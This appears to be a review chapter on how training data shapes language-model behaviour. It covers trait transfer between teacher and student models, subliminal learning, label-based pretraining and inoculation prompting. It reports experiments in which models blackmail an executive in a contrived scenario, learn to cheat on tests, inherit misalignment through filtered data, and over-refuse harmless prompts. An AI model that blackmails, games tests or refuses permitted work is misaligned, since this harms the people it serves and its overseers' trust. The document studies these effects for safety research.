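Engels and Nanda studied three traits of Gemini 3 Flash, using a language model to score each one. To measure negative emotion, they repeatedly told Gemini it was wrong and had its replies rated for distress from 0 to 10. To measure date confusion, they used 800 prompts asking it to summarise documents dated 2026 and counted how often it doubted that the year was 2026. They tested for blackmail in a contrived scenario, adapted from Anthropic, where an AI agent with access to email can use an executive's affair as leverage.

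They then drew 10,000 random prompts from the SFT data for Olmo 3, a model that does not show these traits after its own SFT. They trained the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash separately on four sets of responses to these prompts. One set was the original Olmo data, written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, and the other three came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1.

Date confusion and blackmail persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the responses, but not when the model was trained on the original Olmo data. When Kimi and GLM were the teachers, the student's scores also tended to follow the teacher's. The prompts and the pretrained model were the same each time, so neither can be the main cause of these two traits.

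Blackmail also requires some ability, because the model has to notice the opportunity. Olmo 3 itself almost never did, so its good score is weak evidence about its tendencies. But Gemini 3 Flash noticed the opportunity only slightly less often after training on the Olmo data than after training on the other sets, and when it did notice, the Olmo-trained version was the least likely to blackmail. The Olmo responses therefore changed what the model tended to do, and lack of ability explains little of the difference.

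Negative emotion followed a different pattern. It decreased when the researchers replaced Gemini's usual prompts with Olmo's, but the choice of teacher made no significant difference. The pretrained model also mattered, since Olmo showed much less negative emotion than Gemini after training on the same Olmo data. Gaps in the prompts and the pretraining prior remain plausible explanations for this trait. This difference between the traits is also evidence against the idea that the model learns a single "Gemini" persona with all three traits.

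### Swapping responses and dropping prompts

Google DeepMind's researchers mixed the Gemini responses with the Olmo data to find out which responses mattered. When they chose at random which prompts got Gemini responses, date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share of the mix. Blackmail followed a less regular pattern and seemed to emerge with fewer Gemini responses.

They next selected prompts by content. In 540 of the 10,000 cases, the Gemini or Olmo response involved role-play, and in 734 cases one of them mentioned a date. The researchers either swapped the responses to these prompts for the other teacher's, or dropped the prompts altogether. The results had the same pattern for role-play prompts and blackmail as for date prompts and date confusion:

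| Responses to the selected prompts | Responses to all other prompts | Does the trait appear? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Olmo data | Yes |
| None (prompts dropped) | Olmo data | Largely not |
| Olmo data | Gemini | Largely not |
| None (prompts dropped) | Gemini | Yes |

The first row shows that Gemini's responses to between 5 and 7 per cent of the prompts are enough to produce the trait. Deleting those responses may not remove it, because the last row shows that the other Gemini responses can produce it too. Training on a different teacher's answers to the same prompts prevents it.

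As with Tülu 3's false inventions, deleting examples adds no evidence for a better rule. After deletion, the model's behaviour in role-play depends on its prior and the other 9,460 examples. Swapping the 540 examples instead of deleting them gives the model evidence for "behave like Gemini except in role-play" over "behave like Gemini everywhere".

Engels and Nanda suggest that Gemini blackmails because it is inclined to play roles, and that a student that inherits this inclination will also blackmail. If so, filtering out examples of blackmail targets the wrong thing. They also tried prompts where either response was a refusal, and prompts where either mentioned that the situation might be a simulation. None of these changes affected date confusion more than expected from the number of responses involved, but almost all affected blackmail. Blackmail increased even when Gemini supplied the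 responses to only 89 prompts from WildGuardMix, a safety dataset, and the other responses came from the Olmo data. Blackmail therefore seems to have several sources, and a filter might leave any of them in the data.

### Subliminal learning

A filter can only remove content it recognises. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed that a trait can pass from a teacher model to a student trained on its outputs without any such content. They instructed a teacher to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that broke a strict number format, then fine-tuned the original model, without the instruction, on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, this student chose owls much more often than before fine-tuning. The control was a student trained on numbers from a teacher without the instruction.

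The method worked for other animals and for trees. It also worked for misalignment, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. In another version, a misaligned teacher wrote out its reasoning on maths problems. The researchers kept only reasoning that was correct and showed no misalignment, but the student still became misaligned. Neither the researchers nor the language models they used as classifiers could reliably detect the traits in the data.

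The effect depended on the teacher and student sharing a starting model. Numbers generated by a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano influenced a student based on the same model, but not one based on Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did influence each other, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same earlier version. The numbers evidently influence only models whose weights are similar to the teacher's.

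Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain why. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) puts it this way: if teacher and student start from the same weights, a small enough step of imitation, on any data, cannot move the student away from the teacher as measured by the teacher's own loss. The main idea needs only a little algebra. Let d be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let J be the matrix of how strongly each output depends on each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about J d. If the student takes one gradient step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

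Δ = η · Jᵀ J d

where η is the step size. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

d · Δ = η · ‖J d‖² ≥ 0

A square cannot be negative, so the student never moves in the opposite direction to the teacher. It moves at least partly in the same direction whenever the teacher's change affects the outputs.

Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, and the next number it outputs depends on 0.6a + 0.8b. Raising a also strengthens the model's preference for owls. The teacher's a rises by 1, which raises its numerical output by 0.6. If a student with the same starting weights is trained to match that output, a gradient step of size 1 raises its a by 0.36 and its b by 0.48. This strengthens the student's preference for owls, although it was trained only to predict numbers. In a differently built student whose output depends on −0.6a + 0.8b, the same training step would lower a by 0.36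 and weaken the preference.

The theorem covers one small training step, but real training takes many. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that the theorem gives no guarantee for a whole training run, particularly once the teacher has moved far from the starting point it shares with the student. As the teacher changes more, its outputs at first carry a stronger signal, but the student may recover a smaller share of that change.

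The same effect appears in a simpler system, a small image classifier. A teacher model learns to recognise handwritten digits, but it also has extra outputs that play no part in that task. A student trained only to reproduce those extra outputs on unrelated images, such as random noise, can then classify digits far better than chance. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, attribute this to the layers that the digit outputs and the extra outputs share. Matching the extra outputs changes those layers in a way that also helps the student classify digits. With too few extra outputs, the student picks up less of what the teacher learned.

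In language models, much of the transfer involves a single direction in the model's activations. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found that an instruction such as "You love cats" shifts the teacher's activations mainly in one direction, and that the student learns a similar shift from the number sequences. When this direction was removed from the teacher while it generated the data, almost none of the trait reached the student. Directions taken from one model were much less useful for predicting another model's outputs, which fits the need for teacher and student to share a starting point. In these experiments, traits passed on in this way only when a small adapter was trained on the student, rather than all its weights.

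### Traits that cross between model families

The Gemini results do not fit simple subliminal learning. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different weights, and Kimi and GLM come from other companies, but their traits still influenced the student. The student was also less confused about dates than its teachers but blackmailed more often, so it did not simply copy their level of each trait. The main remaining explanations for the date confusion and blackmail are mild traces of those traits and an inferred persona, and Google DeepMind's experiment cannot distinguish between them.

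*Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) confirms that ordinary text can carry a trait between unrelated models. The researchers trained two versions of Qwen3-32B on 22 scenarios, one to accept harm to people for the sake of its task and the other to avoid it. Both versions then answered science and mathematics questions. The researchers kept only correct answers and used the same questions in both sets. They trained three smaller models with different starting weights on each set, then tested how often these students avoided a harmful action that would help them do their job.

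Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm in 58.7 per cent of cases after learning from the harm-avoiding teacher and in 31.0 per cent after learning from the harm-accepting one. For IBM's Granite-4.1-8B, the figures were 51.5 and 28.1 per cent. The effect was weaker when the teachers were versions of a Mistral model, and Granite showed little difference with those teachers. How often the students answered harmful requests did not consistently follow the teacher, so what they learned was narrower than a general tendency towards safe or unsafe behaviour.

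Tang and Yen tested whether the trait came from the tokens where the two teachers' most likely choices differed. These made up only about 2 per cent of the text and were often ordinary words such as "how" or "rather". Excluding them from training reduced the gap between the two students from 27.7 to 19.6 points for Qwen and from 23.5 to 9.5 for Granite. Excluding the same number of random tokens did not narrow it. These tokens therefore transmit a good part of the trait, but not all of it, and their meaning gives a filter no basis for removing them.

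The traces are easier to see in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, where GPT-4o-mini solved programming tasks under a prompt that encouraged cheating on the tests. The researchers kept only the honest solutions and trained models on them without the prompt. GPT-4o then cheated more than before. GPT-4.1, which already cheated a lot, cheated less after this training, but still more than after ordinary training on honest solutions. Of the 146 training examples, half mentioned a test case in their reasoning and about a third stated an intention to pass the tests. The filter checked only the solutions, so it left this reasoning in, much as a filter for blackmail would leave in Gemini's role-play.

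Filtering can also distort the data. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), filters for three unsafe habits removed 39 to 84 per cent of the biased teachers' outputs, and in one case left examples for only 22 of the 60 prompts. This distortion cannot fully explain why students picked up the habits, because larger students also did so when the filter kept most of the data. Developers also cannot rely on adding more data to dilute a trait. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) finds that more data from the same teacher can make its hidden traits more visible in the student, though the transfer is noisier between model families.

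### When deletion works

Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, provide evidence for the persona explanation. They fine-tuned the midtrained version of Olmo 3 7B on about 25,000 examples from its SFT data and studied seven habits, such as presenting both sides of an issue or telling users that their feelings are valid. They used several data attribution methods to rank the examples by how much each seemed to contribute to a habit, removed the top 10 or 25 per cent, and trained again. For most habits, this worked no better than removing examples at random. Only about 0.2 per cent of the examples combined "valid" with a word like "feeling" or "concern", but removing 10 per cent of the data did not make the model say "your feelings are valid" any less often.

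Poor ranking is unlikely to be the reason filtering leaves the behaviour in place. In a separate test, the researchers mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless chats, and a model trained on the mixture gave misaligned answers 18.7 per cent of the time. A language model then picked 6,000 examples to remove, including 97 per cent of the risky advice, and the rate fell to zero. Removing 6,000 examples at random only reduced it to 13.9 per cent.

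The two cases differ in how the data left after filtering affected the model. Harmless chats did not encourage misalignment, whereas almost any SFT data seemed to bring out the other habits. Olmo picked up most of them even when Rosser and Lee trained it only on programming problems. They suspect that midtraining had already taught the model an assistant persona with these habits, and that SFT mainly made the model adopt it more consistently. Filtering worked somewhat better when they started from a version of Olmo without midtraining, as expected if they are right.

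Refusal was the exception. Programming problems alone did not teach it, and removing the most relevant examples reduced it. Adding such examples to the programming data brought refusal back. Deletion seems to work when a filter can find the examples a behaviour depends on and the rest of the data do not encourage that behaviour.

These experiments used small adapters and about 1 per cent of the full SFT data. The midtrained model also often failed to answer as an assistant, so some habits that seemed to appear in SFT may simply have become easier to measure.

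### Inherited traits in open models

*Open Distillation of Hereditary Traits*, a follow-up to the Gemini work, tested three traits in open models. It again used prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data, this time 20,000, and the teacher and student always came from different model families.

The first trait was negative emotion. The teacher was Gemma 3 27B, which often expresses distress when users tell it that it is wrong, and the student was the pretrained version of Qwen3.5-9B. A language model removed every response with any sign of negative emotion, about 1,000 responses. The student still averaged 0.68 on the ten-point scale, mostly because of mild expressions, and scored higher than a student taught by Llama 3.1 70B. Stricter filtering removed twice as many responses but lowered the score only to 0.63.

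This experiment also tested whether the student behaved like Gemma because it had learned that it was Gemma. Removing all responses that mentioned Google, Gemma or related names stopped the student from identifying as Gemma, but it still expressed just as much negative emotion. That rules out one version of the persona explanation, though the student could still have inferred an easily distressed character without giving it a name.

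For blackmail, the teacher was Gemma 4 31B, which blackmailed in nearly every trial. The trait did not pass to Qwen3.5-9B at all. It did pass to Nemotron 3 Super, a much larger model that had already completed post-training, and there the comparison of dropping and swapping gave the same result as in Gemini:

| Training data for Nemotron | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4.7% |
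| All Gemma responses | 25.8% |
| 844 role-play prompts dropped | 26.2% |
| Same prompts answered by Qwen3.5-9B | 8.7% |

The third trait was the denial of facts that are politically sensitive in China. In a test, Qwen3.5-9B denied about 44 per cent of such facts, and the pretrained Llama-3.2-3B about 1 per cent. After training on Qwen's responses, Llama denied about 35 per cent, even though a filter had removed every response it flagged as related to the subject, only 4 of the 20,000. Adding 660 prompts about China with Qwen's answers raised the rate to 48 per cent, while adding the same prompts with answers from the more honest Gemma 3 27B lowered it to about 5 per cent.

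The main result is the same in the open models as in Gemini: deleting training examples has little effect, while training on different answers to the right prompts has a large one. The results differ on negative emotion, which depended on the teacher in Qwen but not in Gemini. Qwen also did not pick up blackmail from a teacher that blackmails almost every time, so students do not always inherit a teacher's behaviour.

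### Replacing the teacher's responses

Google DeepMind's researchers conclude that filtering is a poor way to remove a behaviour, but that this persistence can be useful. If a developer can get one model to behave well, for instance through reinforcement learning, that model can write the training responses for later models and pass on its good behaviour. Where an existing dataset produces unwanted behaviour, the developer can keep the prompts and have a better-behaved model answer them.

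The new teacher has to write its own answers rather than paraphrase the old teacher's. Tang and Yen had other models paraphrase the responses of their two teachers. In every combination they tried, students of the harm-avoiding teacher still avoided harm more often than students of the harm-accepting one. Paraphrasing also introduced shifts that depended on the paraphrasing model. But replacing the harm-accepting teacher's responses with those of the original Qwen3-32B made the student avoid harm more often and did not significantly change its accuracy.

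Finding the right prompts may be harder than finding a better teacher. It is easy to guess that prompts about dates cause date confusion, but few developers would look for the cause of blackmail in role-play prompts. Replacing every response avoids this search, but it costs more and exposes the student to all of the new teacher's habits, including any that nobody has tested for. A partial replacement can also leave some of the trait behind. After the swap, Nemotron's blackmail rate was 8.7 per cent, still about four times that of Qwen3.5-9B, which had supplied the new answers.

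## Showing a model bad examples that are labelled as bad

Replacing a bad response works when a better-behaved model can answer the same prompt. Most pretraining text has no prompt, so developers usually either keep a document or remove it. They could also keep it and label it as bad. A model trained this way might learn to recognise harmful text and avoid it, whereas a model that has never seen such text can rely only on its prior. But the model might also learn to write the harmful text and ignore the label. There is experimental evidence for both outcomes.

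### Conditional training

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained models with 124 million weights on three tasks: avoiding offensive language, avoiding personal information such as email addresses, and following a style guide for Python code. An automatic scorer rated each sentence or line of code. Their method, which they call conditional training, puts a "good" marker before each sentence or line that scores above a threshold and a "bad" marker before the rest. The model then learns p(text | marker), the probability of a text given its marker. To use the model, the developer starts the output with the "good" marker.

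A formula from Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, helps explain why this works. An ordinary model has to infer from the context what kind of text it is continuing:

p(next word | context) = Σ p(next word | context, kind) · p(kind | context)

The sum is over all kinds of text, which in this case are good and bad. Suppose that the next word is an insult with probability 0.4 in bad text and 0.01 in good text. If the context has a 2 per cent chance of being bad text, the probability of an insult is about 0.018. A few hostile sentences from a user might raise that chance to 50 per cent, and the probability of an insult to about 0.2. If the kind is fixed as "good", the probability of an insult stays at 0.01 in this simple example, whatever the user writes.

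On a scale from 0 to 1, the average toxicity of the ordinary model's output was 0.0141, compared with 0.0011 after conditional training. Korbak and colleagues also tested filtering, in which they discarded the documents with the lowest scores and repeated the rest to keep the amount of training the same. Filtering was the best or second-best method at preventing unwanted text in every task, and it beat conditional training on code style.

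The main advantage of conditional training was that it usually preserved more general ability. In the personal information and code tasks, the filtered models' predictions differed more than any other method's from those of a much larger reference model (GPT-3 for personal information and Codex, a programming model, for code). But when models had 100 attempts at each programming problem, only filtering matched ordinary training. The study therefore supports labelling as a way to keep useful text, but it does not show that a model must see bad text to behave well.

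Both methods also made the models harder to attack. Another language model searched for prompts that would produce bad output, and the scores for bad output were still rising after ten rounds for every method. Early labelling worked better than late labelling. On personal information, the model trained with markers throughout took ten rounds to reach the score that a model with late markers reached after one.

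### Safety Pretraining

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, applied a similar idea to models with 1.7 billion weights. They scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful) and inserted a special tag only in harmful passages, at about 5 per cent of positions, chosen at random.

An algorithm called SafeBeam uses the tag differently from how Korbak and colleagues use their markers. It keeps several possible continuations of a text and calculates how likely the model is to produce the tag next in each one. At every step, it discards the half with the highest probability of the tag, then keeps the most likely of the remaining continuations. This uses the model's learned ability to recognise harmful text to control what it writes.

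Maini and colleagues also added new text based on the harmful documents. They measured the effect by the share of harmful requests that the models answered after safety training and further fine-tuning on mathematics problems:

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| Original web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Safe text and rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
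| The same, with added refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with added moral education | 20.0% |

The rewritten text kept the information but explained its risks, often as a conversation or lesson. The refusals were dialogues in which someone declined a harmful request. Adding the tag and SafeBeam brought the rate down to about 8 per cent.

Training only on the safest text made the model less safe than training on everything, which is direct evidence that more filtering is not always better. However, this filter was very strict, and much of the later improvement came from texts that demonstrate or explain good behaviour, which goes beyond labelling bad examples.

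The model answered about 30 per cent of harmful requests when the researchers used the tag only in fine-tuning, compared with about 8 per cent when they used it in pretraining. The 8 per cent figure comes from the complete recipe, which also included other new texts, so those texts may account for part of the difference.

A follow-up by Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, varied when the tagged and rewritten text first appeared. Until then, each model trained only on safe text. Without SafeBeam, models that got the new text after 20 or 60 per cent of training were the safest straight after pretraining, and the model that never got it was the least safe. With SafeBeam, starting at the beginning generally worked best, perhaps because the model had more practice at linking the tag to harmful text. But when attackers optimised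 a string of characters to add to each request, SafeBeam worked better with a later start.

Models that started on the new text later also saw less of it, so these experiments do not fully separate the effects of timing and quantity. Sam and colleagues point out that more of the text did not consistently make a model safer, which suggests that quantity was not the only cause.

### Toxic text without labels

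*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied whether training a model on toxic text makes its toxicity easier to correct later. The toxic text had no labels, so the experiment tested the effect of exposure alone.

They began with a toy model that had to represent 12 features, each a short repeating sequence, using only four numbers. A model represents a feature as a direction in the space of its activations, and 12 directions cannot all be perpendicular in four dimensions. The researchers defined how entangled feature i is as

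E(i) = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other features j

where vᵢ and vⱼ are directions of length 1. A value of 0 means that the feature is perpendicular to all the others, and 1 means that it shares a direction with another feature. Rare features were strongly entangled, but became less so as their share of the training data grew. If toxicity behaves the same way, a model that has seen little toxic text may represent it in a direction shared with unrelated concepts. Suppressing toxicity would then damage those concepts too.

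To test this in language models, the researchers trained versions of Olmo-1B on about 20 billion tokens of clean web text. They added posts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive content, in proportions from 0 to 25 per cent, and kept the amount of clean text constant. They then trained simple classifiers to detect toxicity from the activity of each attention head. With 25 per cent toxic text, the classifiers' average accuracy was only about one point higher than with none, but more heads yielded highly accurate classifiers. Those heads matter most for steering, a method that shifts a model's activations away from toxicity as it generates text.

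The table compares models trained on no toxic text with models trained on 10 per cent toxic text. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts, and a lower loss means the model predicts ordinary text better.

| Toxic text in pretraining | Later correction | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
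| 0% | Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 10% | Weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 0% | Medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| 10% | Medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 0% | Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% | Strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |
| 0% | Preference training | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| 10% | Preference training | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

Before correction, the model that had seen toxic text was more toxic. After weak steering or preference training, it was clearly less toxic than the clean model, with almost no extra loss. Its advantage is less certain with stronger steering, which also harmed its general predictions more. Medium steering of this model and strong steering of the clean one led to similar losses. In that comparison, the model that had seen toxic text did much better on ToxiGen but slightly worse on RealToxicityPrompts.

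Adding more toxic text soon stopped helping. With steering, toxicity was lowest at 10 per cent toxic text and then rose, though it stayed below the clean model's level. With preference training, 10 and 15 per cent gave similar results and 20 per cent was worse. With supervised fine-tuning, toxic text helped little at any proportion, lowering the ToxiGen score from 39.3 to 37.5 at best. Li, Chen and colleagues do not present 10 per cent as a general rule and recommend finding the right amount by experiment.

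They also tested the strongly steered models with 200 optimised attacks, which succeeded 46 per cent of the time against the clean model and 38.5 per cent against the other model. This difference of 15 prompts could be due to chance. The other model's higher toxicity before steering is a concern for developers of open-weight models, because anyone with the weights can remove the steering.

A model may be able to learn to recognise toxic text without learning to write it. In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) added Reddit posts to the last 4 billion tokens of Olmo-1B's pretraining. They removed toxic sentences from the loss but left them in the context, as Rathi and Radford later did with medical text. The resulting model recognised toxicity better than one trained normally on the same posts, without becoming more likely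 to write it. Training only on the harmless sentences did not improve recognition.

Exposure may matter less for subjects with their own vocabulary, such as medicine. Rathi and Radford found that models trained on filtered data could still reliably tell medical text from other text.

### Code under a warning

In the studies so far, exposure to bad text often helped. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Learning from Negative Examples*, reports a case where a label gave almost no protection. The study fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on several datasets about security holes in code, each mixed with clean code, then asked the models for functions such as database queries:

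| Fine-tuning data | Outputs with vulnerable code |
|---|---|
| None | 16.7% |
| Vulnerable code, presented as correct | 83.3% |
| Vulnerable code under a warning such as "DO NOT USE" | 76.7% |
| Descriptions of vulnerabilities without code | 33.3% |
| Passing references, for example in fiction | 23.3% |
| Extra secure code | 10.0% |

All outputs from the model trained on warnings also contained the warning format. The model had learned to write a warning followed by the code the warning was about.

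The study is small. Every rate is a multiple of one thirtieth, which suggests about 30 outputs per condition. With so few outputs, the warning could have reduced the rate of vulnerable code by 20 points or more without the difference being statistically significant. But the rise from 16.7 to 76.7 per cent is unlikely to be due to chance, so the warning did not prevent the model from learning the code.

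The training objective helps explain why. For a request followed by a warning and then code, the log probability that training increases is

log p(warning | request) + log p(code | request, warning)

Training on this example makes the model more likely to produce the warning, and more likely to produce the vulnerable code after the warning. Nothing in the objective for this example penalises the code. In that objective, "do not use" is only text that comes before the code, whereas a person would read it as an instruction about future behaviour. To learn the prohibition, the model needs other examples in which the code depends on whether the warning is present, such as the same request answered with secure code and no warning.

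Enkhbayar also examined internal features of another model, Gemma-2-2B. A feature linked to running code was highly active both when the model wrote vulnerable code directly and when it did so under a warning. Enkhbayar concludes that the model does not distinguish describing a vulnerability from creating one. This evidence is weak because both outputs contain vulnerable code, so a feature that responds to such code should be active in both.

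Models can also learn false statements from documents that say they are false. *Believe It or Not* (2025) fine-tuned models on synthetic documents about invented facts. Some documents began with a notice that they were synthetic and meant to make the model believe something false. The notices weakened the effect, but training on these documents still made the models more likely to believe the invented facts. The models understood the notices, since they easily recognised that the documents were false when asked directly.

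Yet some labels do affect how much a model learns from a statement. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023) describes an experiment with two arbitrary tags. In the first stage of training, statements with one tag were reliable and helped the models predict other examples, while statements with the other tag were unreliable. In the second stage, the models learned more from new statements with the reliable tag than from those with the unreliable one. The tags had this effect because of the earlier training, so a warning may also need to appear first in examples where it predicts something useful.

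### Adding judgements to ordinary text

Some researchers train models to judge text as they read it. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) inserted a "safe" or "unsafe" verdict after each segment of about 100 words. They followed each "unsafe" verdict with a marker that ends the text. After pretraining, they fine-tuned the model on responses with the same verdicts, so that it would check its own answers and stop if one became unsafe.

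The researchers tested this in an artificial world of drugs and their effects. A text that says a drug can cause heart failure counts as safe there, since patients need to know about side effects. Telling someone which drug to use to cause heart failure counts as unsafe. They removed every unsafe text, but the model could still work out harmful answers from the safe ones. When attackers wrote the beginning of the response, they got a harmful answer 30.6 per cent of the time. After fine-tuning on harmless data, the rate was 43.2 per cent.

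Removing all mention of dangerous effects nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it also lowered accuracy on safe questions from 73.5 to 53.9 per cent. Adding verdicts to the original filtered data gave harmful-answer rates of 7.6 and 2.2 per cent and 75.0 per cent accuracy on safe questions. The improvement came from training the model to give verdicts, since its pretraining data contained no more harmful text than the filtered model's.

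Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, used short comments instead of verdicts. In each comment, an assistant character responds in the first person to the preceding text, based on a written list of values. The researchers added comments to all documents rated harmful and to an equal amount of harmless text, about 10 per cent of documents in total. They compared the resulting 3-billion-weight models with an ordinary model and one that had not been trained to predict the harmful documents. The models trained on comments resisted attacks better than both. Those trained on comments from the start of pretraining also followed the listed values better and made safer choices in new moral dilemmas.

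The researchers then varied the comments in experiments on models with 1.7 billion weights. Third-person comments and plain summaries did little to improve how well a model followed the values. First-person comments also did little when the researchers kept them but stopped training the model to predict the harmful documents. Training on the bad text itself therefore seems to matter for following values, unlike for recognising toxicity in Wang, Finlayson and colleagues' experiment. Commenting on only harmful or only harmless documents worked less well than commenting on both.

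This method did not depend on refusing more often. The small models refused 13.6 to 17.2 per cent of harmless prompts, depending on the comments. The model released by Maini and colleagues refused 33.2 per cent in the same test, so some of its resistance to attacks may come from refusing too readily.

### When a label works

The successful and unsuccessful labels differ most clearly in how developers use them during generation. Korbak and colleagues supply the "good" marker, and SafeBeam rejects continuations that are likely to lead to the harm tag. In the code experiment, the model was free to write a warning, and the vulnerable code followed. Blocking the warning might have prevented the vulnerable code, but Enkhbayar did not test this.

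If a label controls the output, attackers may try to change the label or outweigh it with other text. To make this harder, Castillo and colleagues separated the labels from the text. A separate component of their 3-billion-weight model processes 844 labels for features of the text to come. The part that writes the text can read the labels but cannot change that component's internal representation of them. In tests with adversarial prompts, this control held up better than prompting or steering did in comparable models. The developer also does not have to decide before pretraining which few kinds of text to label as bad.

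The stage of training at which labels are added also matters, but it probably does not explain the whole disagreement. Korbak and colleagues and Maini and colleagues both found that late labelling worked less well than early labelling but still had some effect. The best time to add a label also depends on what it is meant to teach. In Minder and colleagues' experiments, comments added only at the end of pretraining were at least as good at preventing attacks as comments used from the start, but much worse at improving choices in moral dilemmas.

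Model size alone cannot explain the disagreement, because markers worked in a model with 124 million weights and warnings failed in one with 3 billion. Size may still affect how much a label helps. In Minder and colleagues' smaller model, early comments had an advantage of about 4 points in moral dilemmas, compared with 19 in the larger one. The larger model also trained on five times as much data, so either size or data could be the cause.

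The wording of the label also matters. *Believe It or Not* found that notices saying a document was false only weakened its effect, but an instruction to pretend it was true stopped the model from coming to believe it. The instruction gives the model a reason to produce the false statement without believing it. Inoculation prompting applies the same idea by asking for bad behaviour during training.

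## Training on bad behaviour under a prompt that asks for it

Inoculation prompting is a way to train a model on examples of bad behaviour while limiting how much it misbehaves in ordinary use. The developer keeps the bad responses but adds a request for the bad behaviour to the prompts. When the request is left out after training, the model usually misbehaves much less than one trained on the original prompts.

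Two groups developed the method separately. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) worked mainly with GPT-4.1, while Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) used smaller open models. Both papers are called *Inoculation Prompting*, the name Daniel Tan suggested when the groups found out about each other.

### Changing the prompt and keeping the response

Suppose a dataset consists of pairs (x, y), where x is a prompt and y is a response with an unwanted trait. The method has three steps:

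1. Write a short instruction that asks for the trait, and add it to each prompt x to make a new prompt x′.
2. Fine-tune the model on the pairs (x′, y), with the responses unchanged.
3. Use the model with plain prompts x.

Inoculation is most useful when good and bad traits occur in the same responses. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly et al., 2026) gives the example of code that is well documented but has a security hole. A filter that removes the code also removes the good documentation, and if most of the data is like this, little will be left. Rewriting the responses with another model requires a better teacher model. Conditional training requires a score for every passage, whereas inoculation only requires a description of the unwanted trait.

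Tan and colleagues demonstrated the method on mathematics problems whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. After ordinary training, GPT-4.1 answered in capitalised Spanish even in conversations about other subjects. When the training prompts included an instruction to speak Spanish, the model later answered in English, still often in capitals. When they included an instruction to use capitals instead, it later answered in Spanish without capitals. The model thus learned one habit without the other, although every training answer had both.

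### Why a request reduces what the model learns

The loss on a response is −ln p(y | prompt), measured in nats. Suppose a response has a probability of 0.01 under the plain prompt and 0.6 under the prompt that asks for it:

plain prompt: −ln 0.01 ≈ 4.6 nats

prompt with request: −ln 0.6 ≈ 0.5 nats

When the prompt asks for the bad behaviour, the model is already likely to produce it, so training has less to change. Raising the probability of the response to 0.9 would increase its log odds by 6.8 under the plain prompt, but by only 1.8 under the prompt that asks for it. Tan and colleagues suggest that inoculation works because a less surprising response puts less pressure on the model to change its behaviour in general.

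The odds formula leads to a similar conclusion. "Speak Spanish" and "speak Spanish when asked" both predict a Spanish answer to a request for Spanish, so the example has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and barely changes the odds between them. For a model that follows instructions, the prior already favours the second rule. The prompt doesn't ask for capitals, so the model still learns to use them.

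Tan and colleagues regard training on insecure code requested for a class as a kind of inoculation, because the request explains why the code is vulnerable. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* had shown the reverse effect: when solutions were generated with a prompt that encouraged cheating and the prompt was then left out of training, even the honest solutions taught the model to cheat.

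Tan and colleagues tested whether a prompt works through what the model expects. They first taught Qwen2.5-7B to answer in Spanish when told that it was Bob and in capital letters when told that it was Alice. They then fine-tuned it on Spanish answers in capitals. Telling the model that it was Bob during this second stage protected it against learning to answer in Spanish about as well as an explicit instruction did. Telling it that it was Alice gave weaker protection against capitals, and the researchers could not explain why.

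Wichers and colleagues give a rough formula for the effect on any trait:

change without the request ≈ k · (T_data − T_prompt)

Here T_data is how strongly the training responses show the trait, and T_prompt is how strongly the original model shows it when the prompt asks for it. The factor k measures how much of the change carries over to prompts without the request. Suppose the training responses score 90 out of 100 for a trait, and the original model scores 10 normally and 80 with the request. If k is 0.9, inoculated training raises the trait by 9 points in ordinary use. Ordinary training would raise it by 80 points if the model learned to match the data fully.

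The formula also applies to wanted traits, which explains one way the method can fail. In a small experiment with GPT-4.1 mini, Wichers and colleagues trained on playful, brief responses and inoculated against brevity. The model learned to be playful and stayed about as long-winded as before. But when they trained on empathetic, playful responses and inoculated against playfulness, the model didn't learn empathy either. The request for playfulness had already made the original model more empathetic, so it had less empathy left to learn. A prompt that asks for everything in the responses leaves the model almost nothing to learn.

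### Four tests on flawed data

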